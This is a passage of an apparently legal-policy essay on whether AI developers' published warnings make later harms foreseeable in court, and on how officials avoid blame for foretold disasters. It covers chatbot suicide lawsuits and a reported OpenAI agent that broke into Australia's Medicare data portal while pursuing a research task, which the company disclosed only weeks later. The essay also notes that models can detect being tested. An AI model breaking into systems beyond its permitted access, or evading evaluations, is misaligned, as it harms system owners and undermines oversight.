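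Rule 407 would help a developer that added safeguards after the cold-storage accident, but it would not exclude a system card written before the accident. It also wouldn't help if another company suffered a similar break-in after the safeguards were added, because they would then predate the injury. Federal courts have often declined to apply the rule to a company's investigation of an accident, as opposed to the repair that follows. An incident report like OpenAI's might therefore be admissible even when the resulting improvements were not.

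The California Supreme Court doubted that large manufacturers need this encouragement. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), it refused to apply the state's equivalent rule to a strict liability claim over a vehicle's gearbox. The court reasoned that a mass producer would not leave a defect unfixed and risk many more lawsuits and damage to its reputation. That argument is convincing for a defect that is already injuring customers, but weaker for research into a danger that has not yet hurt anybody, because the company can postpone the research without attracting attention.

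A broader privilege could cover safety tests and incident reports themselves. Congress has done something similar in aviation, where plaintiffs seeking damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence. For AI, such a privilege would have serious drawbacks. It would exclude the system card, which may be the cold-storage company's best evidence, and would benefit a developer that ignored its own tests as much as one that acted on them. It also might not reduce litigation, because, as with the apology laws, a victim can still learn from a document that is kept out of court. A narrower privilege could protect a developer's analysis while leaving the underlying logs open to plaintiffs.

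### Rewarding disclosure and punishing silence

Wagner proposed changing the incentives. A court would presume that a manufacturer's chemical caused the plaintiff's illness if the manufacturer had not done minimal testing, the plaintiff had been exposed to the chemical, and the illness was serious and plausibly connected to it. The manufacturer could try to prove otherwise. Minimal testing would restore the ordinary burden of proof. Comprehensive testing that found little risk would give the manufacturer immunity, even if later research showed that the product was harmful. Companies would have five to ten years to prepare.

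This would be hard to copy for AI. Wagner could point to established laboratory screening tests for chemicals, whereas AI models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them. A court could require a developer to run certain tests, but granting immunity because a model had passed them would be rash.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026 as SB 3444, offered immunity on easier terms. A developer that published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on the model's assessments would be liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defines critical harms as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, involving certain weapons or criminal conduct by an AI system acting essentially without supervision.

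The cold-storage company could still sue under this bill because its loss was too small for the bill to bar the suit. The victims of a much larger disaster could not sue if the developer had been merely negligent. The protocol would have to describe the developer's tests and safeguards, but the bill sets no standard for how good they must be. A developer could also skip the publication requirements for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated.

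The bill would still give developers a reason to avoid learning about dangers. Recklessness generally involves disregarding a known danger, so a developer could lose its immunity over a damning internal test. A company that published a weak protocol and looked no further might be safer from liability than one that investigated thoroughly and found something alarming.

PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported SB 3444 and that critics found it unusually permissive. The bill did not get out of committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records three extensions of the bill's deadline before the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3502*, from the same session, proposed product liability rules for AI developers and some companies that use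 their systems.

Some US senators also want more liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push in autumn 2026 for civil and criminal penalties on the makers and users of advanced models when the models are misused. The senators argued that such penalties would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. The penalties might do so, but if criminal liability depended on what a company knew, its employees would have a stronger reason not to write anything down.

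Ramakrishnan suggests penalizing developers for silence. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent independent investigators. In the invented example, the expected bill was $300,000 for the developer that did not test and $720,000 for the one that did. If a developer that did not test had to pay an extra $14 million when it lost in court, the two expected bills would be equal. Any larger penalty would make testing cheaper than not testing, leaving aside the cost of the tests.

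But these penalties would apply only if a victim discovered that the model was responsible, sued and won. They would also have little effect on a developer facing a loss larger than its assets. Ramakrishnan therefore doubts that changes to liability will be enough, and wants the law to make frontier developers investigate their risks before anyone is hurt, with independent experts or officials checking the work.

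## The view that officials can escape blame even for harms that were foretold

Officials who oversee AI developers also receive warnings, and may face fewer consequences than the developers for ignoring them. Victims can sue a company over a danger it recorded, but a minister answers mainly to voters, legislators and party colleagues. Political scientists use the term "blame avoidance" for what officials do, before or after a harm, to escape or reduce blame. Their research suggests that officials do not face consequences merely because a warning is on record.

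### Why preparation wins few votes

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", the tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. If a new rule saves half the voters $100 each and costs the other half $100 each, the losers are more likely to remember it at the next election. Politicians therefore try to keep awkward choices off the agenda, blame someone else, make others decide, or switch their support to the popular option. Sometimes they even give up decision-making power that would have let them claim credit.

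Acting on an AI warning usually imposes a loss that people notice, such as a delayed product, while the benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that a minister would lose two points of public support by restricting a risky model. If the minister does nothing, there is a 10% chance of an accident, and a minister blamed for it would lose 30 points. If the public would blame the minister for only one such accident in three, the expected loss from doing nothing is 10% × 1/3 × 30, or one point, which makes doing nothing the politically safer choice.

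Now suppose that a warning on file would raise the chance of blame to 90%. The minister's expected loss from doing nothing would then be 2.7 points, so it would be better to act. With these figures, a warning changes the minister's decision only if it raises the chance of blame above two-thirds.

Voters don't seem to change this calculation by rewarding politicians who act early, according to the best-known study of the question. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US federal disaster spending in each county with its presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had paid for relief after a disaster, but not where it had spent money on preparedness to reduce damage from the next one. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15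 in future damage.

One likely reason is that people who get a relief payment know about it, while a family may never learn that a drainage project kept its house dry. The benefit of keeping a dangerous AI model off the market would be even harder to see. However, Healy and Malhotra studied spending, not warnings. Voters who give no credit for preparation might still punish an official who ignored a clear forecast of disaster.

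### Three ways to avoid blame

In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, describes three strategies for avoiding blame. Officials can argue about the facts (presentational strategies), delegate responsibility to somebody else (agency strategies), or choose policies that will be easy to defend if something goes wrong (policy strategies). Australian officials provided examples of all three before and after an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare data portal in June 2026. Each of their choices also had an ordinary justification, so this does not prove that they were trying to avoid blame.

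Officials who argue about the facts may dispute how serious the harm was. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, called the breach "completely unacceptable" but said that its direct implications were minor. Such a statement can reduce blame as effectively when it is accurate as when it is misleading, and Albanese may well have been right, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

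Delegation determines in advance who must answer for a failure. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, which advises government bodies and large companies to each "appoint a named executive to be accountable" for the risks from AI. This is sensible because it gives the executive a strong reason to read the warnings, but it also gives ministers somebody to blame if an attack succeeds. Under the White House accord in the United States, officials could similarly blame a missed danger on the auditors that the companies hired.

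Delegation doesn't always protect a minister from blame. Estelle Morris resigned as Britain's education secretary in October 2002, a few weeks after a scandal over A-level grades. Independent boards had marked the exams, a separate regulator supervised them, and Morris had already dismissed the regulator's chairman, but she was still caught up in the scandal. She also gave other reasons for leaving.

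A defensible policy is one that officials can justify by pointing to an established rule or practice. In its response to a Senate inquiry into AI, the Australian Government (2026) planned to keep "established laws" as the foundation for dealing with AI risks, while continuing to review them and setting up an AI Safety Institute. Ministers could cite these laws if an accident happened before parliament had passed new ones. But the policy became harder to defend after the breach. In November, a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly.

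Avoiding blame may not be the best way to keep the public's support. In the experiments reported in Miller and Reeves's *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, people thought better of leaders who accepted responsibility for a crisis than of leaders who deflected it, in both simplified and real-world examples. A minister in a real crisis has other risks to weigh, such as opponents quoting the admission for years and perhaps a prosecutor reading it.

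### New Orleans and Valencia

Two floods show how differently officials can fare after a warning. Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005, flooded most of New Orleans and killed well over a thousand people. Three days later President George W. Bush said in a television interview, "I don't think anybody anticipated the breach of the levees."

Officials had rehearsed for a very similar disaster in July 2004, when people from about 50 federal, state, local and voluntary organisations spent five days in Baton Rouge planning for an imaginary Hurricane Pam. The scenario included winds of 120 miles per hour, up to 20 inches of rain, the evacuation of more than a million people, and a storm surge that flooded New Orleans. But in the exercise the water went over the levees, while in Katrina many of them broke. Taken literally, Bush's remark was about breaches, so the exercise does not contradict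 it.

A few hours before Katrina made landfall, the Department of Homeland Security sent the White House an analysis of what a storm of category 4 or above would do to New Orleans. The analysts expected severe flooding, breached levees or both. Even if officials had expected water to go over the levees but not break through them, they would have had a poor defence under the kind-of-harm rule. Flooding was foreseeable either way, just as burns were foreseeable in *Hughes* even though the explosion was not.

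Bush served the rest of his term after Hurricane Katrina and could not have run for president again. Michael Brown, who ran the Federal Emergency Management Agency, resigned two weeks after the storm, and the next day Bush accepted responsibility for the federal government's failures. His party lost both houses of Congress in 2006, but voters were also angry about the war in Iraq, so it is hard to say how much Katrina hurt him politically. Flood victims also sued the federal government, but their lawsuits could not remove any official from their job.

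Spain's state weather agency issued a red alert for heavy rain in Valencia at about 7:30 on the morning of 29 October 2024, the day of the disaster. The University of Valencia had already cancelled that day's classes. At around one o'clock, Carlos Mazón, the president of the regional government, said publicly that he expected the storm to weaken by about six. He then had a long lunch with a journalist. His government did not send an emergency alert to people's phones until 8:11 in the evening, when floodwater had already trapped or killed many of them. More than 220 people died in the province.

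Mazón blamed central government agencies, which he said had not told him in time how fast the water was rising in a crucial ravine. He dismissed Salomé Pradas, the regional minister for emergencies, and a judge later opened a criminal investigation into her part in the late alert. Protesters demanded Mazón's resignation month after month. On the first anniversary of the flood, relatives of the dead shouted insults at him during the state memorial service. He announced his resignation five days later, on 3 November 2025, and admitted he had made mistakes.

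The timing of the alert contributed to the end of Mazón's career a year later. He used two of Hood's strategies, disputing what he had known and shifting responsibility to other people, and they worked for months.

### Who knew about the Medicare breach, and when

The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach almost three months after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released to parliament in November at a senator's request. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, using an internal model without the usual safeguards of the company's public products. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, the agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal and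 retrieved both public and non-public data.

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare and the portal, had received warnings about its defences. In *Management of cyber security incidents*, the Australian National Audit Office had found that the agency was not well placed to keep operating or recover after a significant cyber incident. The agency had agreed to ten recommendations from the audit.

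By late May 2026, the government's security advisers had also warned about AI in particular, telling agencies to prepare for attacks that used the most advanced models. They advised agencies to fix vulnerabilities, replace or isolate old systems and plan for incidents, according to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that officials feared a "vulnerability storm" that could overwhelm cyber defences.

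More warnings followed before anyone in the government knew that an AI agent had broken into one of its own internet-facing services. On 23 June, Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning* (2026) reported on a joint statement about AI-powered attacks. The July guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate described websites and other internet-facing services as especially exposed.

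Most of these warnings concerned criminals or hostile states using AI as a weapon. The Medicare agent had no malicious user and was too persistent in pursuing a research task. The same repairs would keep out both kinds of intruder, so this difference matters little for prevention. It matters more for the response, because an agency with a plan for criminals may not know whom to call when a company's experiment gets out of control.

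OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by the company's own agent by 12 August, during a review of past training and tests that followed the Hugging Face intrusion. Four weeks later, on 10 September, OpenAI reported it in an email about a "security vulnerability" to an inbox where Services Australia collects tips from the public. The agency asks people who notice a weakness to report it as soon as possible, but its *Report a cyber security system risk* does not allow them to test the agency's systems themselves.

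Staff found the email in a daily check the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard nothing until nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies on reporting by the *Guardian*, adds that Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met Sam Altman earlier that month. According to Marles, Altman did not mention the breach.

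Albanese blamed OpenAI when he disclosed the breach in late September. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that he was angry at the company's delay. As similar intrusions into other government websites came to light, he argued that they strengthened the case for global standards, according to The Queenslander's *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026).

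OpenAI hardly disputed the charge. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for both the intrusions and its response, and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and also mentioned the novelty of the situation. Novelty is a reasonable excuse for some confusion in June, but a weak one for the delay in August and September, since in July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face one day after it noticed suspicious activity on its own side.

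Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not told it. This was awkward for the government because an intruder had entered an official website and its owner had not noticed for twelve weeks. If OpenAI had kept quiet, there might have been no political consequences for anyone.

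In November the government promised a dedicated AI regulator, mandatory safety rules and large penalties for companies that do not report incidents quickly. It also accepted 18 recommendations from an official review, including one to consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said of the criminal law that there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Ministers did not apply the same standard to their own preparations. Marles said the review showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections" and that its agencies were among the best in the world.

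The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has since published its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which says, "Incidents of this nature were warnings months ago and are a reality now." The review criticises OpenAI for reporting the breach late and for how it reported it. It also criticises the government. It found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks, which gives Marles some support, but did not suit an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how new the problem was, so they did not consider its wider implications early enough.

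A government department had therefore acknowledged in writing that such incidents had been predicted. Albanese, Marles and Burke were still in office when they announced the reforms.

### Which warnings cost officials their posts

Mazón was in a weaker position than the Australian ministers because the warning required his government to make a particular decision within hours, and everyone in the province could see on their phones when that decision came. By contrast, the Hurricane Pam exercise left dozens of organisations with a year's worth of work, and no single person had missed a deadline. Australia's cybersecurity advice similarly called for steady improvements at every agency, and few outsiders could tell which agencies were behind.

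But officials who decide late do not always lose office. Ray Nagin, the mayor of New Orleans, ordered everyone to leave the city less than a day before Hurricane Katrina struck, although forecasters had been predicting a dangerous storm since at least the day before his order. Voters re-elected him the following May. He could point to state and federal failures that had been at least as visible on television as his own.

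Officials seem to escape blame much more easily when there is another culprit. Australian ministers had a nearly ideal one in OpenAI, a rich foreign company that had broken into a government website, waited weeks to report it and then apologised. Mazón tried to blame the central government in Madrid, but his own government controlled the phone alerts. Voters' party loyalties also affect whom they blame. In *Attributing Blame*, Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo (2008) asked Americans to rank seven officials by their responsibility for the deaths and damage in New Orleans. People who learned the officials' parties tended to blame officials from the opposing party, but information about each official's duties led to more principled judgments.

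The harm also has to be visible and memorable. Bereaved families kept the Valencia flood in the news for a year, whereas nobody was hurt when the agent copied Medicare statistics. This may be the most important difference, and it has nothing to do with the quality of the warnings. The cases are too few, and the countries' political systems too different, to separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of a precise warning.

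Finally, somebody must be able and willing to remove the official. Brown held his job only as long as President Bush wanted him, and dropping him did Bush little harm. Bush himself had a fixed term. Mazón needed the support of his party, whose national leaders had to consider how his staying in office affected them.

On this evidence, the minister who received the system card before the vaccines spoiled would probably keep the job. The card described a general danger, did not require a decision by any particular date, and named a developer whom the minister could blame. The minister would be in more trouble if the AI Safety Institute had emailed that morning for permission to shut the model down and received a reply only after the refrigeration failed. If the vaccines had also been a hospital's only supply and patients had died without them, that email might end the minister's career.

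## What courts have so far made of AI developers' own warnings

As of early December 2026, no US court seems to have decided whether an AI developer's own warning made a later injury foreseeable. The closest cases, which are about chatbots and suicide, have settled or not yet reached trial. In one, however, a judge was willing to treat the risk as foreseeable before hearing any evidence.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

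Sewell Setzer was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app whose users talk to chatbots that play fictional or famous people. He became attached to characters from *Game of Thrones* and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. She also sued Google, where the founders had developed the chatbot model LaMDA.

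The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed in the *Order* of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025).

The defendants argued, among other things, that they had owed Setzer no duty. In Florida, people normally have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of her son. She argued that the defendants' control of the app was enough, but Conway noted that she cited no authority for this.

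Conway found a duty on other grounds. Under *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.*, a 1992 Florida Supreme Court decision, a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". Courts ask whether the defendant's conduct created a broad "zone of risk" and whether the defendant could control that risk. Garcia had repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew the app was dangerous. Conway concluded that they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing it and could control that risk, so Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty.

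This test helps plaintiffs who rely on warnings, because most warnings are also general. Conway did not ask whether anyone could have predicted that a boy would fall in love with a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen. The cold-storage company would have an even stronger argument under it, because the developer's system card described break-ins very like the one that spoiled the vaccines.

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, which required proof of actual knowledge. Negligence or even recklessness in not knowing would not be enough. Garcia relied on events in 2021, when Google refused to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. She alleged that Google employees had worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text", and that internal reports had revealed the model's defects. Conway held that these allegations, if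 true, went further than ignored red flags and could support a "plausible inference" that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

The quoted concern comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, two of whom had led Google's AI ethics team. The paper was public, but its connection with Google's own staff helped Garcia present it as evidence of what Google knew, not just what it should have known. Its warning is only loosely related to Setzer's death, though. A company could know that people read too much into a chatbot's words without knowing that a particular app was dangerous to children.

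In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, criticises the ruling. He notes that Conway could not consider what Google did about the problem after 2021, or how Character Technologies changed the model. If Google believed that somebody had dealt with the employees' concern, it may not have known of any defect. Goldman expects the evidence to matter at summary judgment, when a judge looks at what each side can prove and decides whether the case needs a trial. He also calls the ruling "extremely dangerous" for the AI industry and says it might give plaintiffs false hope.

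Goldman's point about later repairs is a strong objection to the finding on actual knowledge but a weaker one to the finding on duty, because a company that has tried to fix a danger has foreseen it, and whether the repair was good enough is a question of breach.

In January 2026, before any trial, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. Conway's ruling does not bind other judges, and nobody proved the allegations she assumed to be true. Ramakrishnan nevertheless sees the ruling as early support for his prediction that victims of an egregious malfunction will usually find enough evidence of negligence to reach a jury.

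### The Meta verdicts and internal research

In March 2026, two juries heard evidence of what a technology company knew, although the cases were about social media, not AI models. In New Mexico, the state accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and the jury imposed $375 million in penalties. In California, a young woman known in court as K.G.M. said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages.

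California allows punitive damages only if the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. The K.G.M. jurors must therefore have thought the conduct was worse than failing to notice a danger. Internal documents were important in both trials. In one document that became public during the wider social media litigation, an employee compared Instagram to a drug and the people who worked on it to "pushers".

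A published warning and an internal study can both prove that a company knew of a risk, but a jury may draw different conclusions from them about the company's honesty. In its case against Meta, New Mexico could contrast what the company's staff wrote to one another with what the company told parents. There is much less contrast to draw when an AI developer describes in a system card the same danger its staff discuss internally. The plaintiff would then have to argue that the card understated the test results, or that the company released the model despite knowing of the danger.

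Internal research is also usually more specific than public warnings. A company can study its own users to find out which feature harms which group, whereas an executive's speech about the future of AI isn't about a particular product. The best system cards fall in between, since they report tests of one model but not what has happened to its customers.

Published warnings have a large practical advantage for plaintiffs, who can quote them in the first document they file. Plaintiffs normally get a company's private files only through a leak or discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. If a judge dismisses a case early, it may never reach that stage.

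A published warning can also help the company if the user, or the user's parent, has read it. Under the Florida law that Conway applied, people who already knew of a danger cannot claim that the lack of a warning caused their injury. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known how dangerous it was. That claim would have been very hard to make if she had read a frank account of the risks before he downloaded the app.

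Neither verdict binds other courts, and juries do not explain their reasoning. But the Meta litigation has influenced public officials. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a large settlement over teenagers' use of social media. Two months later, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, making many of the same accusations. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages.

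### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They alleged that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If this is true, the system had recorded a warning about one identifiable boy, which is far more specific than anything in a system card. That would not prove that any employee saw the flags.

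The parents also tried to show that a precaution was available. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The allegation matters for breach because a precaution that a company already uses elsewhere is probably not very expensive. OpenAI could reply that, unlike refusing a request for copyrighted material, ending a conversation with a suicidal person might itself be dangerous.

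OpenAI denied liability in its answer, filed in November 2025. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) quotes its claim that the harm resulted from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. OpenAI pointed to terms of use that forbid teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone from bypassing its safeguards or using it for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help.

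The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes his objection that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

OpenAI had a good legal reason to include the word "unforeseeable". Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence to strict product liability only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company that left the word out might lose the defence before trial. The word also appears in a list of alternatives, so we can't infer how heavily OpenAI would rely on it in front of a jury.

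The rest of OpenAI's answer makes its plea of unforeseeable use difficult to believe. Its terms specifically forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm, and companies do not usually forbid a use they have never imagined. Its other main defence is that it tested GPT-4o, the model Adam used, for effects on users' mental health. The better the testing was, the harder it is to say that nobody expected vulnerable people to use the model in this way.

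OpenAI could narrow its claim by saying that it expected some users to discuss suicide but not that a teenager would get past its safeguards over several months. The kind-of-harm rule makes that distinction less useful. The same facts could help OpenAI on the question of breach if the safeguards were reasonable and Adam had worked hard to evade them.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The post appeared four months after Adam's death, so on its own it is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew while he was alive. It would be much stronger evidence in a case about someone who died after a long conversation the following year.

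OpenAI later added parental controls. Under the *Ault* ruling on repairs, a California jury could consider these controls when deciding the Raines' strict liability claim but not as proof of negligence. Jurors would find that distinction hard to apply.

### Surprise about users and surprise about models

Ramakrishnan found that no AI developer has called its model's misbehaviour impossible to predict or prevent. OpenAI's answer does use the words "unforeseeable use", but they describe what Adam did with ChatGPT rather than how ChatGPT responded. The finding therefore still holds, but it is narrower than it first appears because it covers only what developers have said about their models' behaviour.

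OpenAI has made a similar argument in response to a woman's lawsuit in Florida, which alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing the gunman's intentions and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

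If the judge applies the test from *Garcia*, this argument will be only a partial answer, because the test concerns a general risk, not one man's plans. However, judges are often more reluctant to hold a defendant liable for somebody else's crime than for its own product's malfunction. OpenAI could also argue that *Garcia* is different because Character Technologies allegedly aimed its app at children.

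So far, developers have argued that they could not foresee what people would do, rather than what their models would do. California has barred one version of the argument about models. Under Assembly Bill 316, a 2025 law that Ramakrishnan cites, a defendant may not escape liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still present evidence on causation and foreseeability.

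The cold-storage case would test this pattern, because it involves no suicidal user or gunman whom the developer could blame. The developer might instead blame its customer for setting up the agent badly. If the customer had followed the instructions, the developer would have to claim that the model's behavior surprised it, or drop that claim and defend its precautions.

### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

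*Raine* is now grouped with other suits against OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to coordinate twelve suits against the company and stayed them until a trial judge was appointed. The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers act for some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the state's Judicial Council has since ordered the coordination. One court in San Francisco will handle pretrial work for cases from four counties, so a single ruling on foreseeability could affect all of them.

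The original request covered eight cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In the other three, the plaintiffs survived and allege psychological harm. They may face an additional obstacle, because negligence law recognises a duty to avoid purely emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. A court could dismiss such a claim without deciding what OpenAI should have foreseen.

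The family of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, has made the most direct allegation about what OpenAI knew. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the family claims that OpenAI gave inadequate warnings despite "actual and constructive knowledge" of a danger in ChatGPT's humanlike design. They say the design hid the product's limitations and encouraged people to substitute it for human support. They also allege that OpenAI accumulated a great deal of information about Shamblin's suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT continued to validate them.

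OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o contains a similar warning. The company reported that some early testers had used language suggesting they were forming a bond with the model. It said that such relationships might reduce people's need for human contact, and that the model's lifelike voice could make the problem worse. OpenAI published the card in August 2024, about three months after it first released GPT-4o, so the card is better evidence of what the company knew when it kept the model on the market than of what it knew at launch. In the card, OpenAI also treated emotional reliance as a subject for further study and did not connect it with suicide.

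Related litigation continues in federal court. The estates of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams, have brought separate suits over a murder-suicide in 2025. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her son's delusion that she was conspiring against him before he killed her. OpenAI asked Richard Seeborg, the federal judge hearing the Soelberg estate's case, to dismiss or pause it in favour of the state case. Courthouse News reports that he refused in April 2026 and accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. He was deciding which court should hear the claims and did not address foreseeability.

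Adams's position is closer to the cold-storage company's than the other victims' positions are, because her estate is not suing over her own conversations with the model. OpenAI cannot argue that her misuse caused her death, but it could argue that her son's crime was an intervening cause. A court would then have to decide whether violence by a delusional user was foreseeable.

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the coordination as a move from isolated complaints to large-scale product litigation. That is true of the procedure, but a verdict for the Raines would not necessarily settle how much legal weight developers' warnings carry. The jury could find for them on strict liability without deciding whether OpenAI had been careless, and would not have to explain which documents it found persuasive. Another settlement, like the one in *Garcia*, would also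 leave the question unresolved.

A California appeals court ruling would be much more useful, provided the developer had denied foreseeability and the plaintiff had relied on the developer's own published warning. The court would have to decide whether the warning was enough for a jury to find the harm foreseeable, or whether the plaintiff also needed private evidence. Its answer would bind trial judges in California, where most of the leading developers are headquartered. Courts elsewhere could ignore it, but they would probably read it carefully.

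The cases could also end on other grounds. OpenAI has invoked Section 230, the federal law that protects internet companies from many claims over content that other people provide. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive a chatbot's words. Judge Conway was "not prepared" at that early stage to accept that those words were speech, but another judge could disagree.

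### Suing before a catastrophe

Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, are trying to use companies' warnings in a different way. On 12 November 2026 they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses in San Francisco. They want an injunction, a court order that would bar the companies from further developing their most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

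The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a court to stop a business practice that breaks some other law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include building AI that improves itself and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. No statute explicitly forbids either, so much of their case depends on the argument that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a serious interference with the health or comfort of a whole community.

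The plaintiffs here offer the companies' warnings as evidence of what will happen, whereas in *Garcia* and *Raine* warnings are evidence of what a company knew before somebody died. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups recite the companies' predictions of disaster and then write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." To contest this, Anthropic may have to argue that its own chief executive's estimates are too speculative for a court to act on. That argument would be reasonable for a personal guess, but uncomfortable for a company that asks governments to take the danger seriously.

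The plaintiffs' difficulty is that a harm can be foreseeable without being probable. A risk as large as Amodei's 10% to 25% would easily count as foreseeable in a negligence suit after a catastrophe, but it may not be enough to win an injunction beforehand, because American courts generally stop a threatened nuisance only if serious harm is highly likely. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubt that anyone can sue over AI's existential risk before a disaster happens.

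Courts do sometimes act before harm occurs. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a chemical waste site above an abandoned coal mine, even though the operator had state permits. The court thought it highly probable that the site would cause serious harm. Justice Ryan agreed with the result but wanted courts to be able to accept a lower probability if the harm would be more severe. His approach would suit the nonprofits, but the majority did not adopt it, and California courts do not have to follow either opinion. The Illinois judges also had expert evidence about one site and the chemicals in it, which is easier to assess than a forecast about superintelligence.

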